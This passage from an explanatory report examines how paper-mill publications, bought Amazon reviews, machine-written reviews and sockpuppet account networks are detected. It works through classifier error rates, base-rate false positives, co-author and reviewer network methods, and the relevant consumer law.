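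The 2,500 reports include some that one reviewer reused on several manuscripts and others that appeared under different reviewers' names, but Holst does not count the two groups separately. Only the second group suggests personas, because a real reviewer may carelessly reuse their own text. Holst also gives no yearly figures, so it is unclear whether copying has declined since language models made original reviews easy to produce.

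### Odd phrases and learned templates

Some tools search for nonsense phrases that older paper mills produced by running stolen text through synonym software. The Problematic Paper Screener, a website run by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, searches published papers for a list of these "tortured phrases", such as "flag to commotion" for "signal to noise". It also flags papers with "clay feet", which cite other problematic papers. Volunteers then check the flagged papers and post what they find on PubPeer.

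A non-native writer may use an odd phrase without cheating, so the public list leaves out papers with fewer than five such phrases. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, used the screener's data and found that the share of journal articles it caught rose from 2016 and fell in 2022. They suggest that publishers had begun checking submissions for the phrases, or that mills had reacted. A list of phrases will catch few new papers from an operator who paraphrases with a language model, but it still works on papers that mills published earlier.

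A classifier can learn subtler patterns that no one has listed. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) is based on the idea that mills write titles and abstracts from templates. The researchers matched 2,202 retracted cancer papers that the Retraction Watch database had labelled as paper-mill products with 2,202 presumed genuine papers. They used most of these to train BERT, a small language model, to sort sentences into the two groups. The model scores each sentence of a new paper's title and abstract, then averages the scores. The researchers set a high threshold for flagging a paper to reduce false positives.

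The model correctly classified 502 of 551 papers held back from training, an accuracy of 0.91. It flagged 87% of the mill papers (sensitivity) and passed 96% of the controls (specificity). On a separate set of about 6,200 papers, half of them supplied as suspect by image-checking volunteers, it flagged 87% of the suspect papers and passed 99% of the others. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier studies had found to contain wrong cell lines or genetic sequences, although it was never given that information.

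Scancar and colleagues then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. Because the model misses some mill papers and flags some genuine ones, this figure has to be corrected to estimate the share that came from mills. If p is the true share, the flagged share should equal sensitivity × p plus the false-positive rate × (1 − p). Solving for p gives 6.7% with the error rates from the 551 held-back papers and 10.4% with those from the larger test.

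Both estimates assume that the model errs as rarely on ordinary cancer papers as it did on the controls, but the controls were unusual. A third came from four leading journals, including *Cell*, a third came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and 28% were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 came from Chinese institutions, and those had appeared in the same leading journals. The tests therefore provide the least evidence about how often the model errs on modest, competently written papers from provincial Chinese hospitals, and such papers may make up much of the literature it screened.

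The model flagged 2% of papers with American first authors, so it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 2% of the genuine ones. It flagged 36% of papers with Chinese first authors, but the tests contain too few genuine Chinese papers to show how many of those flags are mistakes.

Scancar and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say their results suggest that the model is not biased against Chinese writing, because Chinese first authors account for 90% of the mill papers it wrongly passed and 47% of all the papers in the two tests. But half the papers in the tests are controls, most of which appear to come from other countries. Chinese first authors probably account for about 90% of the mill papers too, so they would account for about the same share of the misses even if the model missed papers at random.

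A narrow subject also helped the classifier. The cancer model's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are right, works out at about 91 out of 100 on its 551 papers. In experiments reported in *Pub-Guard-LLM* (2025), similar models trained to recognise retracted biomedical papers of all kinds scored 58 to 61 on a general test. The tests differ in subject and in the kinds of retraction they include, so these scores can't be used to rank the models.

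The yearly count of flagged cancer papers rose exponentially until 2022 and then fell slightly. Mills may have changed their templates once they had generative AI, and publishers may have become better at stopping them. PubMed also adds some recent papers late, so the latest counts may be too low. A model trained on retracted papers learns how mills used to write. Because retraction often takes years, mills can use new templates for some time before papers written with them enter the training data.

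### Most flags can be false

Even an accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, 2% of them fake, and its tool correctly classifies 90% of the fake papers and 90% of the genuine ones. It catches 180 of the 200 fakes but also flags 980 of the 9,800 genuine papers. Only about 16% of the 1,160 papers it flags are fake.

The 2% in this example is the base rate. Porter and McIntosh cite the same figure as an estimate of the share of all journal submissions that come from paper mills, but the rate can be much higher at a particular journal. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports an analysis of 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers, in which the share of suspect papers ranged from 2% to 46% across journals. The same tool gives very different results at the two ends of that range.

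| Fake share of 10,000 submissions | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 980 | 16% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 46% | 4,140 | 540 | 88% |

Editors at heavily targeted journals can reasonably treat a flag as a strong warning, but at an ordinary journal most flagged papers will come from honest authors. GIJN reports that the publisher Wiley's new tool flags up to one in seven submissions. If a journal had that flag rate and only 2% of its submissions were fake, at least six in seven flags would be wrong.

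Scancar and colleagues make the same calculation for their own model. If 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the flagged papers would be genuine. If 3% did, which is the estimate they cite for all of biomedicine, about 60% would be. Three journals from a major publisher now use the model on cancer submissions. Staff make the final decision and never reject a paper because of the flag alone. They don't tell authors about flags, to keep mills from adapting. As a result, an honest author may never learn of the suspicion and have a chance to respond.

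Reducing false positives helps more than catching a few extra fakes. If the tool in the example still caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine papers, it would produce 98 false positives instead of 980, and 65% of its flags would be right. If it caught every fake but still wrongly flagged 10% of genuine papers, only 17% of its flags would be right.

A second tool can also reduce false alarms if it errs on different papers. If the journal ran another tool with the same 90% accuracy on the 1,160 flagged papers, and its mistakes were independent of the first tool's, it would flag 162 fakes and 98 genuine papers. About 62% of the papers flagged twice would be fake. A second classifier trained on the same retractions as the first would help much less, because the two would tend to misjudge the same papers.

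### Who publishes with whom

Co-author records provide evidence that doesn't depend on a paper's wording. Strangers who buy places on the same paper usually never publish together again. Porter and McIntosh measure this with the clustering coefficient, the share of possible pairs among a researcher's co-authors who have also published together. In a laboratory where everyone writes with everyone else, the coefficient is 1. If a customer buys places on three papers, each with four different buyers, the customer has 12 co-authors, who form 66 possible pairs. Only 18 of those pairs share a paper, so the coefficient is 0.27. After 20 such papers, it would be about 0.04.

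Porter and McIntosh looked for researchers who had been publishing for less than ten years and had more than 20 papers in a single year. Each researcher's network also needed a combination of size and clustering that occurred fewer than ten times that year. Their most frequent collaborator had to be fairly junior too, since a real student usually publishes with a supervisor. Porter and McIntosh then kept only the researchers in one large group connected by shared papers, which left 2,056 people for 2020 to 2022.

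Porter and McIntosh tested the method against the tortured-phrase list, which uses only the text. At least one of the 2,056 suspect authors appeared on 10% of 3,739 papers from the list, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen papers from the same years. That eightfold difference is good evidence that the two methods detect related activity, though the network method found no suspect author on the other 90% of listed papers. Counting papers by anyone who had published with a suspect raises the overlap to 37%, but 16% of random papers then match too, so a single shared paper with a suspect is weak evidence against an author.

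The pattern is costly for a mill to hide, because the mill would have to sell authorship to people who already work together or pay established academics to take part. Better text generation doesn't help hide it. A customer could still avoid this filter by spreading purchases to stay under 20 papers a year. Some honest researchers also have such networks, including statisticians who help many unrelated teams.

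An invented research group would pass this test more easily than a paper mill's real customers. Fifteen personas who always publish together have a clustering coefficient near 1, as a close-knit laboratory does. Kersjes's personas left traces by reviewing and citing one another, but a count of co-authors does not use review or citation records.

Checks of relationships also turn up a lot of misconduct that involves no invented people. Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) describes a tool that searches publication records for past collaborations between authors and the editors who handled their papers. Across two publishers, the tool found more than 10,000 papers that broke the journals' rules on such relationships. A journal that uses relationships as a sign of fabrication has to distinguish fabrication from ordinary favouritism.

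### When the tools disagree

Publishers often run several tools on the same submission. The open-access publisher Frontiers ran three on more than 37,000 submissions. At least one tool flagged 8,649 of them, about 23%, but all three flagged only 396.

All three tools flagged the same 396 submissions. If they had flagged papers independently, they would have agreed on at most about 23, so the overlap is at least 17 times what chance would produce. The tools must be responding to something in common, which could be fabrication or a feature of genuine papers that causes all three to flag them wrongly, such as stock phrasing in a particular field.

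The figures also show that the three tools cannot all be both sensitive and precise. If each tool catches at least 90% of fakes, each misses at most 10%, so all three must agree on at least 70% of the fakes. Since they agreed on only 396 papers, at most about 566 papers could be fake, and over 8,000 of the 8,649 flagged papers would be genuine. If nearly all the flagged papers were fake, the average tool would have missed about a third of them or more. To find out which is closer to the truth, publishers need a sample of papers that staff have investigated whether or not a tool flagged them.

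This makes it hard to choose a rule for acting on flags. If Frontiers investigated only the 396, it would save much work but miss any mill whose papers set off only one tool. Investigating all 8,649 would mean questioning nearly a quarter of its authors. Adding tools adds to this burden. If a publisher used 20 tools and each wrongly flagged 1% of genuine papers, independently of the others, 18% of genuine papers would receive at least one flag.

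### What the industry stops and what gets through

Publishers share their tools through the STM Integrity Hub, which the trade association STM launched in 2022. The Hub runs their submissions through tools from several companies and can show when a manuscript has gone to more than one journal or publisher at once, which no publisher could see alone. It was screening just over 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024). The two later rows in this table come from fact sheets by STM (2025) and STM (2026).

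| Date | Screened per month | Publishers | Tools | Intercepted per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 125,000 | More than 35 | 15 | About 1,000 |
| June 2026 | 200,000 | More than 50 | 20 | About 1,000 |

Screening grew by 60% between the two dates, but the number of submissions intercepted stayed at 1,000. The new publishers may attract fewer mills, or the mills may have become harder to detect. It may also be that nobody updated the number, since the 2026 sheet still gives September 2025 as the date of its data. AIP Publishing, a member, describes the number as based on participating publishers' estimates. It counts submissions suspected of coming from mills, and there is no figure for how many of those suspicions proved right.

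If 2% of the 125,000 monthly submissions in September 2025 were fake, the Hub stopped at most 40% of those 2,500 fakes. The share could be lower because some of the papers it intercepted may have been genuine. A paper mill can also submit an intercepted paper to another journal, and Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) notes that the Hub's members are a small part of the world's thousands of publishers.

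The people who report these successes have an interest in them. The Hub charges publishers fees based on how many submissions they receive, according to STM's *Integrity Hub*. STM also commissioned *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), a report based on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations. Chris Graf, research integrity director at Springer Nature, chairs the committee that commissioned it and told Times Higher Education that he hoped it would make publishers' unseen work more visible. Day, who estimated that up to 2% of scientific works published in 2022 came from mills, now directs Clear Skies, which supplies one of the Hub's tools. These interests don't make the figures wrong, and *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* acknowledges that publishers still struggle with false positives. But a count of interceptions makes a publisher look effective without showing how many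 fakes it accepted.

When paper mills openly advertise authorship for sale, they identify some of their own articles, which gives an outside measure of what gets past journals' screening. *Nature*'s 2026 analysis covered advertisements for about 400 articles. Its journalists found 53 of these in print, and 48 of those (91%) were still in the literature.

The 53 are a minimum, since a mill can change a title between the advertisement and publication. Dividing 53 by 400 wouldn't give a failure rate for screening, because some of the other articles may never have been sold or written, and journals may have rejected some.

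Some of the advertised papers may contain real research. Porter and McIntosh describe a lead author who sells places on a sound paper through a mill without telling the other contributors. A text classifier has nothing to detect in such a paper, and their network method would flag the buyer only if they had published more than 20 papers in a year. If an advertisement names the article before publication, someone can expose the sale by saving a copy and comparing it with the published author list.

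## What market data show about fake product reviews

Sellers on Amazon advertise for reviewers much as paper mills advertise authorship. Researchers who followed those advertisements knew which products sellers were buying reviews for before they read any reviews. This probably makes fake product reviews the best-measured kind of fabrication. In most other studies, researchers have to guess which cases are fake and then test their method against the guess.

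### Watching sellers buy reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020, the assistants picked posts roughly at random and found the advertised products on Amazon, for a sample of about 1,500 products. In 2020 there were about 23 such groups on a typical day, each with an average of 16,000 members and 568 new review requests a day.

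A seller posts a photograph and some search words. An interested member messages the seller and finds the product by searching Amazon, because a direct link might alert the company. The member buys it at full price and posts a five-star review, ideally after ten days. The seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Sellers accepted only people in the United States who had written reviews before.

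These reviewers are real people rather than personas. They used their own accounts and bought the product, so an identity check would pass them all. They misrepresent only the independence of their opinions. Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label doesn't help either, since it appeared on 98% of the reviews that Amazon later deleted and 96% of those it kept.

The cost of a bought review explains which sellers want one. The seller refunds the reviewer the price plus sales tax, pays PayPal's fee, and bears the cost of making the item, but receives the price minus a commission from Amazon. Let m be the seller's margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the item. With a typical sales tax, a PayPal fee of 2.9% and an Amazon commission of 8%, one review costs (1.175 − m) times the price. Each extra genuine sale earns (m − 0.08) times the price, so a review pays for itself after (1.175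 − m)/(m − 0.08) extra sales.

For a $25 product that costs $15 to make, a seller needs 2.4 extra sales to cover the cost of one fake review. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs 8.1. Sellers therefore gain most from fake reviews of products with a high price and a low production cost. Posting fake negative reviews of a rival's product is more expensive because the attacker pays the rival's full price, and the rival's lost sales may go to some other competitor. Sherry He and colleagues saw sellers ask only for positive reviews.

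Products whose sellers bought fake reviews already averaged 4.4 stars when the first advertisement appeared, against 4.2 for competing products, and half had at least 45 reviews. A shopper who trusts a good rating backed by dozens of reviews would have trusted most of them. Almost none were from well-known brands, though such brands may recruit reviewers through channels that a Facebook search doesn't reveal.

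### What happened when the buying stopped

Once sellers began recruiting fake reviewers, the weekly average rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5 and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. The gain in ratings began to fade after about two weeks. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a summary of the same work by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that the average fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 in the eight weeks after the last recruiting advertisement, as one-star reviews became more common.

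The researchers conclude that the sellers were mostly hiding poor quality. If good products had used bought reviews to get noticed, satisfied customers would have kept the ratings up. One-star reviews rose especially sharply for newly listed products, whose sellers have the best excuse for buying a first few reviews. The evidence is fairly strong, but sales of these products were already falling before the sellers advertised, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

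To measure the effect on sales, the researchers used Amazon's unusually large deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during this purge paid for reviews but got little benefit, so their products show roughly what happens without fake reviews. Compared with them, the other sellers who bought reviews improved their sales rank by about 16%. The comparison adjusts for changes that affected all products in a given week. It can't fully remove unusual shifts in demand for particular goods at the start of the pandemic, and humidifiers were the most common product in the sample.

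### Why shared reviewers give a seller away

He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, asked whether someone could identify the buyers without seeing the Facebook groups. They added 2,714 competing products to the sample and built a network linking products that shared a reviewer. They then trained classifiers on different kinds of information about 80% of the products and tested them on the rest.

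| Information used | Accuracy | Buyers caught | Non-buyers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 81% | 75% | 86% |
| Words of the reviews | 77% | 56% | 93% |
| Photographs | 60% | 34% | 79% |
| All of these | 86% | 83% | 88% |

About 36% of the products were known to have bought fake reviews, so a rule that classified no product as a buyer would have been right 64% of the time. Predictions based on photographs were less accurate than that. Two network measures, a product's centrality and its clustering coefficient, predicted nearly as well as the full set of measures. The clustering coefficient here is based on shared reviewers instead of shared papers.

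The network model outperformed the text model, but by less than the share of buyers caught suggests. The text model wrongly flagged the smallest share of non-buyers, although He and colleagues say that catching more buyers matters to a platform that wants to avoid false positives. If only 5% of products had bought reviews, about 21% of the network model's flags would be right, against 29% of the text model's. A platform could set a stricter threshold for either model. Across all thresholds, the network model ranked a random buyer above a random non-buyer 89% of the time, against 86% for the text model.

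The better argument for using the reviewer network is that a seller can't easily hide the reviewers its product shares with others. If two products each have 50 reviewers drawn at random from N people, they will share 50 × 50/N of them on average. Amazon's Home & Kitchen category has 6.1 million reviewers, so two honest products would share 0.0004 on average, or one reviewer in about 2,400 pairs of products. If both sellers recruit their 50 from the same Facebook group of 16,000, the average is 0.16, nearly 400 times higher. Real shoppers are less random than this, since people who buy one kitchen gadget often buy another, so honest products overlap more than the calculation implies. But recruited reviewers also overlap more, because many group members are inactive and sellers draw from a smaller pool.

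This calculation doesn't use the text of the reviews. A seller could have a language model write every review in a different style, but the same people would still have posted them. To reduce the overlap, the seller needs more reviewers, and middlemen make that harder. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021), which draws on interviews with 36 review agents and 38 paid reviewers, describes rings in which agents organise the work, and an agent who serves several sellers is likely to send them the same people. A seller could instead open hundreds of new accounts and use each once, but every account would have to make a purchase, and platforms tend to be warier of new reviewers than of experienced ones.

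He et al. also tried the method without any known buyers, on all of the roughly 65,000 Home & Kitchen products. An algorithm sorted the products into 20 groups, and two groups with 3.4% of the products held about 70% of the likely buyers. This is weaker evidence than the test on known buyers because the researchers' own classifier picked the likely buyers, using much of the same information as the sorting did.

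A newer version of the approach needs only public data. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used it to recover 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had observed independently. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products with reviewer recruitment seen in Facebook groups. In a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, the method placed about one in eight verified five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, in apparent recruitment networks.

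The 87% figure describes the most extreme cases, and precision usually falls further down such a list. The one-in-eight figure is not a count of bought reviews, because genuine customers also review products whose sellers recruit reviewers. Amazon has at times allowed people to review free or discounted goods if they disclosed it, and those reviewers could form tight networks too.

It is also unclear what a platform should do about a flagged seller. Amazon mostly pursued the people who wrote the reviews, while He and colleagues would prefer that it pursue the sellers. But if a network match led to a ban, a seller could get a rival banned by buying five-star reviews for the rival's products. He and colleagues therefore suggest lowering a suspect product in search results, which removes the profit and does less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

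### Earlier substitutes for the truth

Before researchers observed purchases of fake reviews, they needed another way to decide which reviews were fake. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid 400 online workers a dollar each to write a glowing review of one of 20 Chicago hotels, as if the hotel's marketing department had asked for it. They matched these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels, which they presumed genuine.

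Three students judged whether 160 of the reviews were fake and were right 53%, 57% and 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. One student called fewer than 12% fake, though half were. A classifier that combined word patterns with psychological categories of words was right nearly 90% of the time.

The result shows that readers are poor judges of fake reviews, and later work has given little reason to doubt that. The classifier's 90% accuracy is harder to carry over to real markets, because it may partly have learned how hired strangers write in eight minutes, the average time they took. Ott and colleagues also found signs that liars struggle with spatial detail, but a language model can take the layout of a room from the hotel's website or other guests' reviews.

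Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, treated restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious, roughly 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fraud. They found more filtered reviews at independent restaurants, at those with low ratings and at those with close competitors. But a study that takes its labels from a filter can't find the fake reviews the filter misses. This matters because Yelp's filter was less likely to catch long reviews, and paid reviewers on Amazon write long ones at the seller's request. The reviews Amazon deleted were longer on average than those it kept.

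### Looking for machine-written reviews

Language models should have made fake reviews cheaper, but it is hard to show how much sellers have used the models to write them. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where people rate companies. They compared reviews from the seven days before and the seven days after each of ten dates on which OpenAI cut prices or released a model, without labelling any single review as fake or machine-written.

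Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it has linked the review to a confirmed transaction or experience. Lerman and colleagues assumed that fakers mostly post unverified reviews, so a change that affected only those would suggest AI use. After the ten dates, the share of one-star reviews among unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. The effect came from new models rather than price cuts and was strongest three to five days after the event.

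If the rise applied evenly to all the unverified reviews in those weeks, it would amount to about 1,900 extra one-star reviews across 72,000 companies. The researchers suggest that firms used the new models to attack competitors. That is plausible because an attacker on Trustpilot doesn't have to buy the rival's product first, while an Amazon reviewer usually would. Trustpilot may also remove fake praise more effectively than fake complaints, leaving more of the complaints visible. Earlier work by Gambetti and Han, which the paper cites, found that machine-written reviews tended to give higher ratings.

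The finding is only suggestive. The analysis allows for chance differences between companies, but all the companies share the same ten dates. Anything else that affected only unverified reviews in a few of those weeks could produce a similar result and make it look more certain than it is. The researchers expected machine-written reviews to resemble one another, but the similarity of the texts did not change measurably. The design captures only changes around the ten dates, so it can't show what share of Trustpilot's reviews are machine-written.

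Companies that sell detection software publish estimates of the share of reviews written by AI. Readers should be cautious about these figures because the companies benefit from high numbers, and a percentage from a private classifier is of little use without its error rate on genuine reviews from the same site. Lerman and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in earlier research that textual markers can reliably identify machine-written reviews. Even correctly identifying a review as machine-written wouldn't prove it fake, since genuine customers also use AI writing tools.

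### What removal figures leave out

Lerman and colleagues cite Trustpilot's transparency reports as showing that the company removes about 6% of reviews a year as fake, and that automated systems find about 82% of those. The paper describes the 6% in one place as a share of unverified reviews, but elsewhere doesn't limit it to them. Unverified reviews make up 40% of the published total, so 6% of them would be only about 2.4% of all reviews.

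A steady 6% is also weak evidence that the platform is keeping up. The figure would stay the same if the number of fakes doubled while the share the filter caught halved. The total also includes genuine reviews that the filter removed by mistake.

Amazon's case gives a better idea of what removal achieves, because the researchers knew which products had bought reviews and checked their pages repeatedly. Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on those products, compared with 23% on the comparison products. The deletions seem well targeted, but they came more than 100 days after posting on average, while the average campaign lasted 23 days and half lasted six days or less. The products also kept their improved position in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting stopped. A large removal total can therefore include many reviews that had already earned the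 seller money. It also leaves out fakes that stayed up, and outsiders can't see how many reviews Amazon blocked before publication.

### Consumer law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first case over paid fake reviews in February 2019, against a supplement seller that had bought Amazon reviews. Its 2024 rule on reviews made this practice easier to punish. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices and gives the maximum civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

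One ban covers writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. It applies to invented customers whether a person or a model wrote the text. Another ban covers paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, as the Facebook sellers did. The remaining bans cover reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection, supposedly independent review sites that a company controls, the suppression of negative reviews, and fake followers or views.

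The penalty is far larger than the gain from a fake review. Suppose a seller buys one review of the $25 product, which costs $15 to make, and it brings in five extra sales. The seller earns about $21 after paying for the review, so a 1-in-2,600 chance of paying the full penalty would cancel the profit. But the seller is hard to reach. In their sample, He and colleagues matched about 70% of products to US trademark records, and 84% of those matched belonged to sellers in China.

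The UK puts more of the duty on businesses that publish reviews. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews and required these businesses to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without first going to court. This approach fits the evidence from Amazon, since a platform can see purchases and accounts across all its sellers and can act without finding a seller abroad.

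Recent US cases have combined claims about reviews with other allegations. In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims about shipping, purchase problems, supply chains and the suppression of negative reviews, Newsroom America reported. Suppression distorts a rating without using fake reviewers, so a search for suspicious reviewers would not detect it. In October a federal court halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which the FTC accuses of defrauding people who wanted help with sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), partly through deceptive reviews.

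### Words, purchases and accounts

The clues in the Amazon and hotel studies differ mainly in how hard they are for an operator to fake. Varying the wording now takes almost no effort. An image model can generate a photograph of the product on a kitchen table, and a simple script can spread the reviews over several weeks to smooth out odd gaps and bursts in the metadata. The text model identified 56% of buyers of fake reviews in 2022, when most paid reviewers presumably wrote their own reviews, and would probably identify a smaller share now.

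A purchase costs money, and an account with a believable history takes time to build. Sellers therefore reuse accounts, and the shared accounts connect their products. AI agents could reduce the work of building accounts by running many of them for months, but each account would still need a way to pay and somewhere to receive the goods, and those details can also connect accounts.

The network method is much weaker on sites where people can post reviews without buying anything. An operator promoting a fabricated consultancy can give each invented client a new account and a single review, so that the public pages show no shared reviewers. Any remaining links would be in sign-up times, devices and network addresses, which are usually visible only to the site.

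## How sockpuppet networks were linked to one operator

A website's private records of sign-up times, devices and network addresses are usually the best evidence that one operator runs several accounts. Investigators outside the site have to rely on the accounts' public activity. The table lists the main clues, who can see each one, and how unrelated accounts could share it.

| Clue | Who can see it | Innocent reasons for a match |
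|---|---|---|
| Network address and device | The site, and people it authorises | A shared office, home or mobile network |
| Web domain and hosting | Anyone, though the owner's name is often private | The same hosting company or website builder |
| Timing | Anyone able to collect posts in bulk | The same time zone or news event |
| Repeated text and links | Anyone able to collect posts in bulk | Slogans, templates, press releases |
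| Writing style | Anyone with enough text | The same dialect, job or language model |
| Profile images | Anyone | The same image generator or stock library |
| Payment | The payer, the seller and the payment company | One agency working for separate clients |

### Connection records and Orangemoody

Wikipedia lets a small group of trusted volunteers see connection records that are hidden from other editors, who see only the edits. The volunteers use a software extension called CheckUser to look up the network addresses an account has used and every edit that came from a given address. An investigator who starts with one suspicious account can list its addresses, find other accounts that used them, and read what those accounts wrote.

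In 2015 Wikipedia volunteers spent two months investigating a ring they called Orangemoody, after the first account they uncovered. Its members looked for rejected drafts and deleted articles about businesses and individuals. They then contacted the subjects, sometimes posing as Wikipedia administrators, and demanded money to publish an article and protect it. The ring may have caused some of the deletions itself. On 31 August the volunteers blocked 381 accounts.

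The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, attributed 381 accounts to one coordinated group because their edits were so similar (infoDOCKET, *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts for Dishonest Editing*, 2015). Editors also deleted 210 articles that the accounts had created, so at least 171 of the accounts had created none of the deleted articles. Connection records are most useful for accounts like these, because an account that only touches up or approves other accounts' work leaves little public behaviour to compare.

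Wikimedia Foundation staff took an active part in the Orangemoody investigation, according to *Orangemoody sockpuppet case sparks widespread coverage* (2015) in The Signpost, a newspaper by Wikipedia's editors. In a 2013 case involving about 250 sockpuppets of the firm Wiki-PR, the Foundation had only monitored the volunteers' work.

Wikipedia's investigators can usually see connection records from only the past couple of months (University of Sydney, *Wikipedia sockpuppetry*, 2015). If a ring has run for years, CheckUser can link only its recently active accounts, and volunteers have to link the others by behaviour.

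An operator can keep personas from sharing an IP address by giving each one its own rented connection and browser. This was possible long before generative AI, but it is hard to do every time, and careful operators still make other mistakes. *Paid editing with political connections* (Smallbones, 2020) describes a paid-editing firm with twelve sockpuppets that would probably have escaped notice if it hadn't made two seemingly minor editing mistakes.

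### How much an outsider can infer from comments

Kumar, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, used connection records to label sockpuppets and then tested whether public behaviour was enough to find them. They studied nine discussion communities that used the comment service Disqus. They first discarded the IP addresses used by the most accounts, because those probably belonged to shared networks. They then counted accounts as sockpuppets of one person if, in at least three discussions, the accounts had posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. This identified 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups.

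A classifier trained on the accounts' activity, writing and interactions scored 0.68 at identifying individual sockpuppets, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. This means it would rank a random sockpuppet as more suspicious than a random ordinary account 68% of the time. It scored 0.91 at identifying whether the same person ran both accounts in a pair.

The gap between 0.68 and 0.91 is encouraging for detecting AI personas. A language model can easily make a single account look ordinary, but the pair classifier uses similarities between accounts, and an operator has to plan across the whole group to remove them.

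The 0.91 probably overstates how well the classifier would work on a live site. Kumar and colleagues found that pairs of sockpuppets were more likely than ordinary pairs to post in the same discussion at the same time, but their definition of a sockpuppet already required this. An operator who used separate IP addresses would not appear in their data. A large site also has billions of pairs to test, so even a small error rate would produce more false links than real ones. The groups averaged only 2.25 accounts, so the study is mostly about people with one extra account rather than operators running fifteen personas.

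Writing style was one of the clues. The sockpuppets wrote shorter posts than ordinary users and used "I" more often. Investigators can also compare the punctuation, spelling mistakes and frequency of common words in two accounts. Shared habits used to be good evidence of a single operator because people find such habits hard to suppress. A language model can now remove them, and two strangers who use the same model with similar instructions may sound alike.

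### Networks of similar accounts

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021) developed a general procedure for comparing accounts. It works on public data and needs no examples of known fakes.

1. Choose a behaviour that independent people would rarely share, such as posting the same images or using the same hashtags in the same order.
2. Connect each account to every image or hashtag sequence it used.
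3. Score each pair of accounts by how much they have in common, giving less weight to popular items.
4. Drop the weak connections, and treat the clusters that remain as possibly coordinated.

Suppose two accounts have each reposted 20 messages, 15 of them the same. Cosine similarity, a common score, divides the number of shared messages by the square root of the product of the two totals, which gives 15/√(20 × 20) = 0.75. If ten of the shared messages were viral posts that nearly everyone reposted, and the method ignores them, each account has ten messages left, five of them shared, and the score falls to 0.5.

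Pacheco and colleagues applied the procedure to five cases on Twitter, including the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency manipulation. They used a different behaviour in each case, so the investigator has to guess which one will reveal the operator. A search for shared images will miss an operator whose accounts post different images, though a search based on timing may find those accounts.

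The result of the final step depends on where the investigator sets the cut-off. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from a version of this procedure applied to tweets about the 2019 UK general election. That version compared only the most influential users and kept those connected by the top 1% of similarity scores. A cut-off like this always flags some accounts, even if none are coordinating. Di Marco and colleagues call the flagged accounts coordinated but don't claim they are inauthentic, because the data can't establish which accounts are genuine.

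Account creation dates are another public clue. DFRLab's *Twitter’s Hong Kong Archives* (2019) examined accounts that Twitter had identified as part of an operation against the Hong Kong protests. Of these, 119 were created on 30 August 2017 and 97 on another day. But leading accounts had earlier joined retweet campaigns in several parts of the world, and one called "Joe" had posted spam in Arabic and Indonesian. DFRLab suspected that "Joe" was a commercial spam bot later used for politics. A shared creation date may therefore identify the supplier of the accounts, and two customers who bought from the same batch would look like one operator.

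Outsiders mostly study networks that a platform has already found. From 2019 to 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. Renée DiResta, a former researcher there, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the platforms decided what to remove and the researchers examined it afterwards. This let outsiders check the platforms' conclusions.

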